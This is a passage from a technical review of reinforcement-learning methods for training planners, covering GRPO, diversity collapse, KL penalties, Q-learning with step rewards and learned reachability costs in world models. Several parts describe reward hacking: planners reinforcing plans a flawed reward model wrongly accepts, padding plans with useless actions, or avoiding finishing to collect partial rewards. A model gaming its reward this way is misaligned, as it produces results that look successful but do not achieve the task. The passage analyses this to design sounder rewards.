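The compact format only dropped time stamps, brackets and an end marker from the plans. The average fell by nearly 11 points, again mostly because of one domain, this time Blocksworld. Without Blocksworld, it would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Neither change would affect a planner that worked purely from states and actions, so the two collapses suggest that the models were sensitive to surface form. This may not be true of every planner trained with GRPO. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains compact models to plan for robots under safety constraints, found comparable results whether the input was PDDL, structured English or a narrative. Its tests used 200 problems from four domains. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol and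 Claude Sonnet 5, prompted directly without such training, solved 26.5% and 31.0% of them.

### Supervised training on one's own successes

Wang and colleagues analyze mathematically what a reward adds to supervised training. They represent planning as a graph in which each state is a node with its own token. The model reads a start and a target and writes the nodes in between. Their main experiments used a random graph of 100 nodes and a very small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They first trained it on about 20% of the connected start–target pairs, with ten random paths for each pair. They then trained it with a reward on the same pairs and tested it on the others.

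The analysis assumes that the model chooses the next node based only on the target and the current node. Under that assumption, supervised training reproduces the frequencies in the data. If seven training paths towards D go from A to B and three go from A to C, the model learns to choose B 70% of the time and C 30%. If no training path towards D passes through A, the data don't determine the choice. Supervised training gives the model no way to join a known path from A to B with one from B to D, as a person could.

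The reward training uses policy gradient, the basic method from which PPO and GRPO derive. For one sampled path, leaving out any KL penalty, it minimises

loss = −R × (sum of the log-probabilities of the steps)

R is 1 for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one. Incorrect paths therefore drop out, and what remains is exactly the supervised loss on the correct paths that the model has written itself. (GRPO also pushes down plans that score below average, so the match is not exact there.)

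Policy gradient's advantage over ordinary supervised training comes from the data. The policy keeps sampling new paths, including some correct ones that were missing from the original data, and training on these can help it find others. In the experiments, more supervised training on the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, whereas policy gradient raised it.

The same idea can work without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), each generation of a language model is trained on plans from earlier generations. After five generations, the model solved roughly three times as many problems in Blocksworld and Sokoban and five times as many in Rovers. In *ProtoReasoning* (2025), He, Chen and colleagues used VAL to filter a model's answers to PDDL problems, then trained on the ones that passed, together with similar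 data for logic puzzles. Their model's score on a separate planning test rose from 46.7 to 53.0. It also gained four points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though the experiment did not separate the effect of the planning data from that of the puzzles.

### Diversity collapse

Training a policy on its own successes has a side effect called diversity collapse. The policy finds fewer and fewer different solutions, even when it could keep all of them without losing any reward.

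Suppose B and C are equally good next nodes, and the policy chooses each half the time. In ten sampled paths, chance might produce six with B and four with C. All ten are correct and earn a reward of 1, so the update favours whichever node came up more often, and the probability of B might rise to 55%. The next ten paths will contain 5.5 with B on average, which matches the new probability, so nothing pulls it back towards 50% and it keeps drifting at random. The drift slows near the extremes, because a policy that chooses B 99% of the time will usually sample B ten times out of ten, and eventually the policy gets stuck on one path.

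Wang and colleagues prove that once the policy makes only correct choices, its expected KL divergence from the uniform distribution over those choices never decreases. They also measured diversity by sampling 100 paths for each pair and counting the different correct ones. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% and stayed there, while the count continued to fall until it reached one path per pair. By then, further training was also lowering accuracy on the test pairs.

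GRPO should partly avoid this, because when every plan in a group is valid, all the advantages are zero and the drift stops. But while some attempts still fail, GRPO reinforces whichever valid plans it happens to sample, and the valid plans it did not sample become less likely.

Most of the evidence on language models comes from mathematics. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared models' correct solutions before and after GRPO. One measure of the solutions' diversity fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on the much harder OlympiadBench.

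*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that would fit this pattern. It uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reward training typically raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k for large k, so the model becomes more reliable on its first attempt but loses solutions that it used to find occasionally. According to the paper, once a model can solve a problem, further training on it adds almost nothing to what the model can solve and only concentrates probability on the solutions it already produces most often. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above that of the original model on difficult benchmarks.

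Collapse also makes training less efficient. As the attempts within a group become more alike, they more often earn identical rewards, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. *STARE* (2026) notes that this limits the number of useful training steps and that sampling more randomly only delays the problem.

A policy becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, so a fall in diversity is not always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes calling a collapse harmful only if the model loses distinct correct strategies and does worse either at large k or on unfamiliar problems. One reliable route may be enough for a planner until something blocks that route.

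### What a KL penalty buys and costs

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues work out where training settles when the penalty has weight λ. Every choice that the policy still makes then has a probability proportional to

(probability in the initial model) × exp(p / λ)

where p is the chance that the choice leads to a valid path. For example, suppose the initial model chooses B 60% of the time, C 10% and D 30%, and that B and C always lead to the target while D never does. The final probabilities would be:

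| Choice | Initial model | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (valid) | 60% | 74% | 85.5% |
| C (valid) | 10% | 12% | 14.2% |
| D (invalid) | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

B stays six times as likely as C in every column, so the policy keeps both valid routes. But a strong penalty preserves the initial model's mistakes too, and with λ = 1 the policy still goes wrong 14% of the time. A valid route that the initial model hardly ever took will also stay rare. The penalty is therefore most useful when the initial model is fairly good.

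A second experiment added pairs that the model had not seen during supervised training. Without a penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but forgot some of the old ones. With a strong penalty, it learned the new pairs less well. The best compromise was a very small penalty weight, 0.0001.

### Q-learning and step rewards

Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, an older method that researchers rarely use for language models. It learns a score for every possible choice, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, the algorithm moves the score towards

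reward for this step + best score available at the next node

With an outcome reward, the model receives 1 for reaching the target only if every move along the way was legal. All earlier steps earn 0, so the score for moving to a node B is the best score available at B, whether or not the graph has an edge from the current node to B. An illegal jump is not penalized when it happens, and the scores at the next node depend only on that node and the target, not on how the model got there. Wang and colleagues prove that if training keeps trying every choice and converges, the scores for all next nodes other than the target end up equal. The model then has no basis for choosing among them, and in the experiment its accuracy fell almost to zero.

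Step rewards solve this. The model now gets 1 for arriving at the target and −1 for any move that the graph does not allow. The scores settle at these values:

| | Target reachable from the next node | Target not reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Legal move | 1 | 0 |
| Illegal move | 0 | −1 |

Each move's score is adjacency + reachability − 1. Adjacency is 1 if the move is legal and 0 otherwise, and reachability is 1 if the target can be reached from the next node and 0 otherwise. The model learns adjacency directly from the penalty, while reachability spreads backwards from the target. The best score becomes 1 first at nodes one move from the target, then at the nodes that lead to them, and so on. This signal never reaches a dead end, so a legal move into one stays at 0.

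All valid choices end up with the same score, so training doesn't push the model towards a single path. Sampling must strongly favour high scores, though, because with four choices scored 1, 0, 0 and −1, a standard softmax would pick the right one only 53% of the time. Q-learning with step rewards did significantly better on the test pairs than policy gradient, and it worked about as well when another model had produced the paths. However, it learned more slowly when training included unfamiliar pairs.

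Wang and colleagues also applied the methods to Blocksworld with four blocks. Supervised training missed some of the rarer legal moves. Policy gradient recovered more of them, and Q-learning recovered nearly all. But this experiment used every pair of states for training, and in the main experiments the test pairs came from the same graph as the training pairs. A new planning domain would have a different graph, so the adjacencies learned from the old one would not help.

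Step rewards also need a way to judge each move, such as PDDL rules or the labels Pisano and Navigli took from a planning program.

### Other planners, and whether they transfer

Other researchers have trained planners in similar ways, though often with a reward for resembling a reference plan instead of reaching the goal. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to cook in a simulated kitchen. Most of the reward was for choosing the same next action as a larger expert model. They tested it on ten new kitchen layouts, three times each:

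| Recipe | Supervised only | With GRPO | Expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 30% | 73% | 53% |
| Cheeseburger | 57% | 70% | 73% |
| Double cheeseburger | 13% | 30% | 20% |

The small model could beat its expert partly because it had learned only from the expert's successful and shortest attempts. After training on double cheeseburgers, the model made plain burgers 50% of the time, but after training on plain burgers it never completed either of the harder recipes. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for transfer to easier tasks, but it only limits how much worse the trained model can be than the initial one. The permitted loss grows by 4δ with every remaining step, where δ bounds how differently a policy acts in training and test situations that call for the same action. With ten steps left and a δ of 0.025, the formula allows success to fall from 100% to zero.

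Liu and colleagues based 80% of their reward on how much of a reference plan appears in the model's plan in the right order. On household tasks like those in training, success rose from 42% after supervised training to 55% after GRPO, and from 26% to 50% on tasks that need long plans. In a different simulator, the final model scored 22%, compared with 15% for the original model. Liu and colleagues give no score for the supervised stage alone in that simulator, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reward. The plan-matching part of the reward divides the number of matching actions by the length of the reference plan, so a model can add useless or harmful actions between the right ones without lowering that part of its score.

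For tasks without exact rules, *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) trained a planner to decide which searches and calculations to run. The reward depended on whether a language model judged the sequence of steps complete. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 51.6% of 855 difficult questions correctly, compared with 45.2% when the reward depended on the final answer. The judge is far from perfect, since a larger one agreed with human labels only 75% of the time.

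GRPO is not always the best algorithm either. It did worse than PPO in Li and colleagues' tests. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 18% for GRPO and 21% for direct preference optimisation, which came last among the nine designs in the previous section.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) reports the most encouraging evidence of transfer. It trains a model to propose, judge and edit solutions with feedback from a solver. This greatly improved results on Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with renamed symbols. It also improved results on trip planning, calendar scheduling and logic problems, none of which the model was trained on. Trip planning and scheduling differ substantially from the training tasks, but the model mainly learns to translate a description into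 symbolic form, which may transfer more easily than the ability to find a plan.

Planners that don't use language models have come closer to reliable generalisation, at least to new problems within a domain. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) uses graph neural networks, which take in objects and their relations directly rather than as text. It aims to solve close to 100% of test problems, and it attributes most of the remaining failures to limits on what the network can represent and to the complexity of the problems, not to reinforcement learning. Belcamino and colleagues also list representation among the likely causes of their model's failure in new domains, and if they are right, a more accurate reward would not have helped.

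## How can a model learn to score whether a goal is reachable?

The exact scores described so far all require someone to write down the rules. VAL needs a PDDL file, and so do the heuristics that Gehring and colleagues used for shaping. A robot with a camera usually has only recordings of earlier attempts, so a model has to learn from them which states lead to which. Recordings contain detours and failures and leave out most of what could have happened, so the model's scores depend heavily on how researchers turn the recordings into training labels. Where an exact planner exists, it can supply the labels instead.

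### Goals reached by accident

A value function is goal-conditioned if it takes the goal as a second input, so that one network can score any state against any goal. In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) used such a function to break long tasks into short ones. The function predicts how close a policy will get to a goal within a given number of steps. Their planner searches for a sequence of intermediate states, each of which the policy can reach from the one before. If any one of these states is out of reach, the plan fails, so they minimised the largest distance by which the policy was predicted to miss a state. This worked better than minimising the sum of those distances.

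A policy that is still bad at reaching goals produces few successes to train on. The usual remedy is hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017. Suppose a robot sets off for the kitchen and is in the hall after 30 steps. It didn't reach the kitchen, but the recording still shows how to reach the hall in 30 steps. Any later state in a recording can serve as the goal for any earlier one, so an episode of 100 steps contains 5,050 examples.

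Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, give a full recipe. Their function V estimates the number of steps still needed, so lower is better. For each update they draw a state and a goal. If the recording reaches the goal within the next n steps, the target is the actual number of steps. Otherwise, leaving out the discount, it is

y = n + V(state n steps later, goal)

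where V on the right is a slowly updated copy of the function itself. Building targets from the function's own estimates lets it combine recordings. If one episode goes from A to B and another from B to D, the estimate from A to D becomes the steps from A to B plus the estimate from B to D. Supervised training on whole paths could not join them like this in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

Relabelling alone gives no examples of unreachable goals, because every hindsight goal is one that the recording reached. Sommer and Schilling therefore also draw some goals from other episodes. From a dead end, the target keeps adding steps to an estimate that never falls to zero. With a discount factor of 0.98, the estimate climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, the highest possible cost.

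Recordings also contain detours. Suppose half the recorded routes between two states took 10 steps and the other half took 20. Ordinary regression would settle on 15, although the recordings show that 10 is possible. Expectile regression corrects for this by weighting errors unequally:

loss = |τ − 1[V > y]| × (V − y)²

The term 1[V > y] is 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.1, overestimates have a weight of 0.9 and underestimates only 0.1. The estimate settles where 0.9(V − 10) equals 0.1(20 − V), which is at 11 steps. Sommer and Schilling go as low as τ = 0.03, which would give 10.3. (They also replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors.)

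This optimism is risky when outcomes depend on chance. If the 10-step routes were lucky, the function scores the state as if the planner could repeat them at will. In the text game where "go down" works only 75% of the time, a function with a very low τ would value the command almost as if it always worked.

The network must also allow for moves that cannot be undone, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, so its measure must be able to differ between the two directions. Sommer and Schilling's network does this by adding an ordinary distance between the two states to a term that can be large in one direction and zero in the other.

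### The number of steps between two frames

A simpler method is to train a network to predict how many steps apart two frames of a recording were. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for TwoRoom, a simulated world in which a dot moves between two rooms joined by a doorway. An encoder turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The network receives both embeddings and their difference, and outputs a single non-negative number. For frames recorded at times i and j, the label is |i − j|. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

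The planner's success depended heavily on the choice of training pairs. It reached only 35% of its goals when the network was trained on 100,000 pairs no more than 50 steps apart, but 97.5% when the pairs evenly covered the whole length of the episodes. A planner that starts far from its goal has to compare states that are all far from it, and short pairs don't train the network to do that.

The label has two weaknesses. It is the same in both directions, so it can't represent irreversible moves, and it measures elapsed time instead of the shortest time. *Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second weakness with a recording of a robot that grasps a nut, drops it, and grasps it again 107 steps after the first grasp. The two grasps are nearly the same state. The paper defines reachability as 0.95^d for a goal d steps away, the same formula as for the value of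 a state, so elapsed time would give 0.95^107, or 0.004. The paper's goal-conditioned value function, trained with expectile regression, gives 0.80, which corresponds to about four steps.

### Reachable within 80 steps, or not

A classifier predicts whether a goal is reachable without estimating how many steps away it is. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning*, Qian, You and colleagues (2023) took pairs of states from the same recording and labelled a pair reachable if the states were within 80 steps of each other. The network outputs a probability p that the pair is reachable. Its loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a reachable pair and −log(1 − p) for an unreachable one. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 for a reachable pair and 2.30 for an unreachable one.

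The network is small and quick to train, which is useful because the recordings come from a policy that keeps improving. But the cut-off discards information. A pair 5 steps apart gets the same label as a pair 75 steps apart, while a pair 85 steps apart gets the opposite label. The two grasps of the nut, 107 steps apart, would count as unreachable from each other, although the label only means that this policy took longer than the cut-off on this occasion.

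Qian and colleagues use the classifier to choose intermediate goals, much as Nasiriany and colleagues did, but their formula adds up the scores along the chain, so it can favour a chain that is impossible to complete. Three links at 0.9 and one at 0 total 2.7, while four links at 0.6 total 2.4. They also use the classifier to encourage exploration, giving the policy a bonus for finding a state that looks hard to reach from every state in its memory.

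### Labels from an exact planner

Recordings show only what somebody did, but an exact planner can work out what would have happened after any action. To build PDDL2PRM, their dataset of labelled actions, Pisano and Navigli repeated the following procedure for each planning problem:

1. From the current state, sample several random actions, including illegal ones.
2. Use the planner to label each of them.
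3. Turn the action into an ordinary English sentence with a template, and store it with its label.
4. Make the first move of a shortest plan, and start again from the new state until the goal holds.

There are five labels. In the sample Blocksworld problem, C starts on A with B alone, and the goal is A on B on C. The possible first moves illustrate four of the five:

| Label | Reward | Meaning | Example |
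|---|---|---|---|
| Not executable | 0 | A precondition does not hold | Put A on B, while C is still on A |
| Dead end | 0.25 | The goal is unreachable afterwards | None in Blocksworld; in Sokoban, push a box into a corner |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | The shortest plan from the new state goes back through an earlier one | Put B on C |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | Legal, but not on any shortest plan | Put C on B |
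| Optimal | 1 | On a shortest plan | Put C on the table |

Putting B on C, the move that the subgoal count rewards, earns only 0.5 here. The labels are still fairly coarse, since a suboptimal action earns 0.75 whether it wastes one move or ten. The order is also debatable, because a dead end ranks above an illegal action, even though a program could refuse the illegal action and let the planner try again.

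The finished dataset has 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, whose shortest plans average about eight actions. Pisano and Navigli turned a language model into a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, by adding a small network that outputs the score after each step. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the step's label.

Because the template sentences are stilted, the planning data was mixed with an equal amount of mathematics data. Some of this came from PRM800K, which people labelled by hand, and some from Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by how often a language model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. The Math-Shepherd scores also measure reachability, but only for that language model.

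In the tests, each model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, which is low if either is low. Pisano and Navigli held one domain, Rooms, out of training:

| Model and other training data | Known domains, without planning data | Known domains, with it | Rooms, without | Rooms, with |
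|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PRM800K | 54.6 | 90.8 | 25.7 | 80.7 |
| Llama, PRM800K | 50.2 | 94.5 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 2.9 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen, existing reward model | 44.0 | 92.1 | 17.3 | 90.3 |

The results in Rooms are encouraging, given that Belcamino and colleagues' planner solved no problems in unfamiliar domains. The ability to judge a step may well transfer more easily than the ability to write a whole plan. But these models were four to five times as large as that planner, they read plain English instead of PDDL, and Rooms is only one domain. They also found the first error in only 75–83% of flawed solutions in Rooms, compared with 97–99% in known domains.

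Models trained with the planning data also scored 3 to 14 points higher on MR-Ben, a test of reasoning in subjects such as physics, medicine and logic. Some of this gain may be due to more training, because these models had seen more examples than those trained without the planning data.

It's less clear how well these models score whether the goal is still reachable. Dead ends are rare in the data because most of the domains can be solved from almost any state. The procedure also follows only optimal actions, so every labelled action starts from a state on a shortest plan. A planner that has already made two mistakes may be in a state that the training data doesn't cover. Pisano and Navigli tested only how well their models score actions and did not train a planner with them. Doing so would need care, because a planner that received 0.5 or 0.75 for every wasted move could get more reward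 by never finishing.

### Three costs in TwoRoom

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested how much a learned score improves planning in TwoRoom by changing only the objective that the planner minimised. The experiment used LeWorldModel, a world model, or network that predicts the effects of actions. Its encoder turns an image into an embedding of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates the next embedding after a given action.

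The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 300 action sequences, each covering 25 environment steps, and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. It keeps the best 30, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times. Originally, the best sequences were those with the smallest squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of the goal image.

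In an earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) trained his own version of LeWorldModel. The planner using it reached 94% of goals that were 25 frames ahead in a recording, but only 26% of goals 100 frames ahead. The predictor's errors accumulate over a long sequence, but this does not seem to explain the drop. When Singh ran the predictor for 75 steps, its error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never plans more than 25 steps ahead.

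The problem was the planner's cost function, squared latent distance, which is the squared distance between embeddings. It rises with true distance only when the states are close together. It is nearly flat beyond about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a remote goal can lower the cost. Consistent with this, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started in 26 of 37 failed attempts.

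The embeddings contained the dot's position, which a linear formula could recover to within 1.7 units on average. According to Li and colleagues, latent distance barely reflects position because the directions in the embedding that encode it account for less than 1% of the squared distance. The rest comes from features that are little help in planning where to go.

Nor does better prediction guarantee a useful distance, as Sommer and Schilling prove. Suppose the current state has the embedding (0, 0) and two goals have (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first goal is closer. Now multiply the first coordinate by ten in every embedding, and adjust the predictor to match. Its predictions are exactly as good as before, but the first goal is now five times as far away as the second. (LeWorldModel's training also pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution. This limits such stretching but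 does nothing to make distance match the number of steps.)

Singh tried two other costs without changing the world model. The position-based cost applies the linear formula to the predicted and goal embeddings, then measures the straight-line distance between the two resulting positions. The temporal cost is a small network trained without position data to predict the number of steps between two frames of the same recording.

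The planner attempted the same 50 episodes with each cost. "Released" below means the weights that LeWorldModel's own developers published:

| World model | Goal | Step limit | Squared latent distance | Position-based cost | Temporal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's | 25 frames ahead | 50 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's | 100 frames ahead | 150 | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Singh's | 100 frames ahead | 50 | 20% | not reported | 92% |
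| Released | 100 frames ahead | 150 | 14% | 70% | 34% |

On Singh's own world model, the temporal cost raised long-range success from 26% to 98%. It did better than the position-based cost even though it predicted straight-line distance less well (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.99).

Singh attributes this result to the wall. He compared pairs of states that were the same straight-line distance apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. When the wall was in between, the temporal cost was 24% higher on average, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. The position-based cost is the same in both cases by construction. The temporal cost therefore reflects something about reachability that can't be determined from positions alone.

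That account is plausible, but the difference between 98% and 88% is only five episodes, and Singh does not test it for significance. Singh ran both costs on the same episodes, so a standard paired test would give a p of either 0.06 or 0.13, depending on which episodes failed. The temporal cost's advantage over the position-based one might therefore be chance, though the improvement over squared latent distance is far too large to be.

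The labels were also quite inaccurate measures of the shortest route. With the new costs, the planner typically reached goals "100 frames ahead" in 24 to 49 steps, so the recordings had taken at least twice as long as necessary. This did little harm, since the planner only has to rank its candidates correctly, whatever the scale of the costs.

Singh did all of this work alone on a laptop, in one toy environment, with one training run per checkpoint (a saved version of a model). In his earlier paper, planning worked 39 percentage points better in one type of episode than in another, but on a different checkpoint the difference was −6 points, which is a good reason to be careful with such results. The 100-frame test is also unusual because recordings are at most 101 frames long, so it can use only full-length recordings, each with just one possible starting frame.

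One of Singh's broader claims goes further than his data. He measured squared latent distance on four checkpoints, and long-range success did rise with the rank correlation between latent and true distance:

| Checkpoint | Rank correlation with true distance | One-step prediction error | Success at 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's run 2 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Singh's run 0 | 0.85 | not reported | 66% |
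| Singh's final version | 0.45 | 0.12 | 26% |
| Released | 0.42 | 0.41 | 14% |

Singh adds that success falls as prediction becomes more accurate. The worst predictor did have the highest success rate, but his final version both predicts and plans better than the released one. The checkpoints also differ in several training settings, so the table can't show what made the distances more useful.

### When the learned cost scores imagined states

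On the released weights, the order of the two new costs was reversed. The planner reached 34% of the goals with the temporal cost and 70% with the position-based one. Singh attributes this to the network having learned from embeddings of real frames, whereas during planning it has to score the predictor's embeddings of imagined states.

On Singh's own checkpoint, the embeddings of real and imagined states were similar, and the network's average error rose only from 12.5 frames on real states to 12.9 on imagined ones. With the released predictor, which is less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 frames to 18.0. A linear formula is less sensitive to such drift, because a small shift in the embedding can change the position estimate only slightly. Nasiriany and colleagues similarly warned in 2019 that their value function was reasonable only for goals resembling the states it had trained on.

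Singh then retrained the network on imagined states too, which reduced its error on them to 8.2 frames. The 34% result comes from the retrained network, and he gives no figure for the original. On his own checkpoint, the temporal cost had succeeded 98% of the time even though the error was larger, at 12.9 frames. The mismatch he measured is therefore very unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The remaining problem may come from the imagined states used to train the network, which were generated from recorded actions. CEM tries thousands of unrecorded action sequences and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, including some whose cost the network badly underestimates. Singh did not test this explanation. He recommends a learned cost if the predictor is accurate, and otherwise the simplest cost that ranks distances correctly.

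### Other world models and real robots

Li and colleagues had published nearly the same remedy three months earlier, with better controls. They trained LeWorldModel's temporal cost with three random seeds and tested each on 100 episodes with distant goals, half of them across the wall. They also kept the test episodes out of the training data. Success rose from 7.0% to 96.7%. When they trained the same network on the same pairs with shuffled labels, success was 0%, so the gain came from the temporal information, not just from adding a network. On PLDM, another world model, the temporal cost raised success from 32.7% to 84.0%.

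They also looked for conditions where the method fails. In one test, success fell to 0% when the training recordings did not cover the doorway properly, and reached 100% when coverage was balanced. The method also had difficulty when they rotated the wall, and its benefits were less clear in PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. A network trained on elapsed time learns about the routes in its recordings, and a new layout may require different ones.

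Sommer and Schilling compared latent distance with their goal-conditioned value function in three environments, using the same CEM planner. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to move into a given pose, and in Cube a robot arm has to move a cube:

| Task | LeWorldModel, latent distance | LeWorldModel, learned value | PLDM, latent distance | PLDM, learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
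| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3% | 73.0% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Reacher, 25 steps | 98.7% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 75.3% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 75.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0% | 77.7% | 58.7% | 69.3% |

(The Cube figures flatter every method, because a robot that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time at 25 steps and 45% at 100.)

In Reacher, latent distance already worked very well, and replacing it with a learned value function made the planner worse. The value function helped most with distant goals in TwoRoom, where the planner has to get around a wall, but only with one of the two world models. With the other, PLDM, it did not help CEM at all. Yet when Sommer and Schilling replaced CEM with a planner trained to improve its own plans, the planner reached 94% of the goals with the same value function. The problem in that case was the search, so a poor result doesn't necessarily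 mean that the score is bad.

Gao and colleagues apply learned reachability to real robots. They learn it from videos without any record of the robot's actions, and use it to pick a few frames from each video as subgoals. A video model then learns to generate such frames for new tasks, and a small policy moves the robot from one to the next. In 20 attempts at each task, the robot folded a cardboard box 40% of the time, compared with 10% when the subgoals were evenly spaced. It packed unfamiliar combinations of objects 65% of the time, compared with 20% for evenly spaced subgoals.

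The choice of frames depends on more than reachability, however. The method also considers how much of the task each frame has completed and how evenly the frames are spaced. Gao and colleagues left out these criteria in turn on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks:

| Criteria for choosing subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| Spacing only | 81.8% |
| Spacing and reachability | 74.2% |
| Spacing and progress | 78.0% |
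| Reachability and progress | 83.8% |
| All three | 91.2% |

Adding reachability to spacing alone lowered the robot's success rate, but adding it to spacing and progress together raised the rate by 13 points. The easiest frames to reach are often the ones where the robot has hardly done anything yet.

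## How do planners exploit errors in a learned goal reward, and what reduces it?

A reward model can judge nearly every plan correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 candidate plans, and 1% of them reach the goal. The reward model accepts 90% of the plans that reach the goal and only 2% of those that don't:

| | Plans | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 10 | 9 |
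| Do not reach the goal | 990 | about 20 |

The model judges about 98% of the plans correctly, yet only 9 of the 29 or so that it accepts (31%) reach the goal. False positives (rewards for failed plans) lower this share much more than false negatives (missing rewards for successful plans). Accepting all ten good plans would raise the share only to 34%, while halving the number of false positives would raise it to 48%. The share is low because failed plans are so common. For a policy that already succeeds half the time, 98% of the accepted plans would be good.

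Picking one accepted plan at random still raises a user's chance of success from 1% to 31%. Training is riskier because it repeats the selection. Good and bad plans earn the same reward once the model accepts them, so training reinforces whichever the policy finds most often. Flawed plans may well be easier to find, for example because they skip a difficult step. The policy may also settle on a single plan through the random drift described earlier. If all 29 accepted plans start out equally likely, that plan has a 69% chance of being bad.

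A trained reward model normally gives the same plan the same score every time, so if it accepts a bad plan once, that plan earns the full reward on every attempt. Random errors would be less serious. A bad plan accepted on 2% of attempts would earn 0.02 on average, compared with 0.9 for a good plan, so enough attempts would reveal the difference.

### False positives and false negatives

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the two kinds of error on a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand close to a target point. In some runs they changed a set share of the negative rewards to positive (false positives), and in others they changed a set share of the positive rewards to negative (false negatives). The arm learned the task even when a very large share of its successes earned a negative reward, but its performance dropped sharply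 as the share of false positives rose.

They explain that a false positive encourages the policy to return to a state that does not achieve the task. After a false negative, the policy can still learn to reach the goal if it is rewarded for reaching another goal state.

This explanation fits errors that always occur in the same states, but the experiment flipped rewards at random. Suppose the rewards are 1 and −1. If 20% of the negative rewards become positive, the average reward is 1 at the goal and −0.6 elsewhere. If 20% of the positive rewards become negative, the average is 0.6 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. The gap is 1.6 in both cases, and the best policy stays the same.

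False positives add more noise than false negatives. If 10 of 1,000 steps end at the goal, the false positives add 198 misleading rewards to the 10 genuine ones, while the false negatives leave 8 genuine rewards and no misleading ones. A learned reward's errors don't average out as these do, so they probably do more harm than the experiment suggests.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a reward should have no false positives, even if that means many false negatives. Their robot gets a positive reward only if its observation exactly equals the goal observation. Two camera images are almost never identical, so this rule needs hindsight relabelling to produce any successes. In 45% of the training examples, they replace the goal with the observation the robot reached on that step, so the reward is always positive. In another 45%, they replace it with a later observation from the same attempt, and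 the remaining 10% keep the original goal.

Many of the negative rewards are still wrong, because the robot may be close enough to the goal without matching it exactly. A filter removes some of them by discarding any example with a reward of −1 but an estimated value above 49, since the robot was probably at the goal already. With γ = 0.98, a robot that stays at the goal has a value of 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50, while a robot that first receives −1 can have a value of at most −1 + 0.98 × 50, or 48.

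Aiming for one exact state can waste time when any nearby state would do. If no two acceptable states are more than d steps apart, the best policy under this rule arrives at most d steps late.

In simulation, policies that saw only camera images came nearly as close to their goals as policies trained with the true reward. Three learned rewards based on embeddings failed at the hardest task, pushing a rope into a given shape. Lin and colleagues attribute this to policies seeking out states that had a high reward but did not achieve the goal. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds. The method also needs a complete observation of the goal, so it cannot represent an instruction such as "put the book in any empty slot".

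### Rewards from vision-language models

A vision-language model can score how well an image matches a goal described in words. It turns both into embeddings of the same kind, and the reward is usually their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that such a reward can be worse than none.

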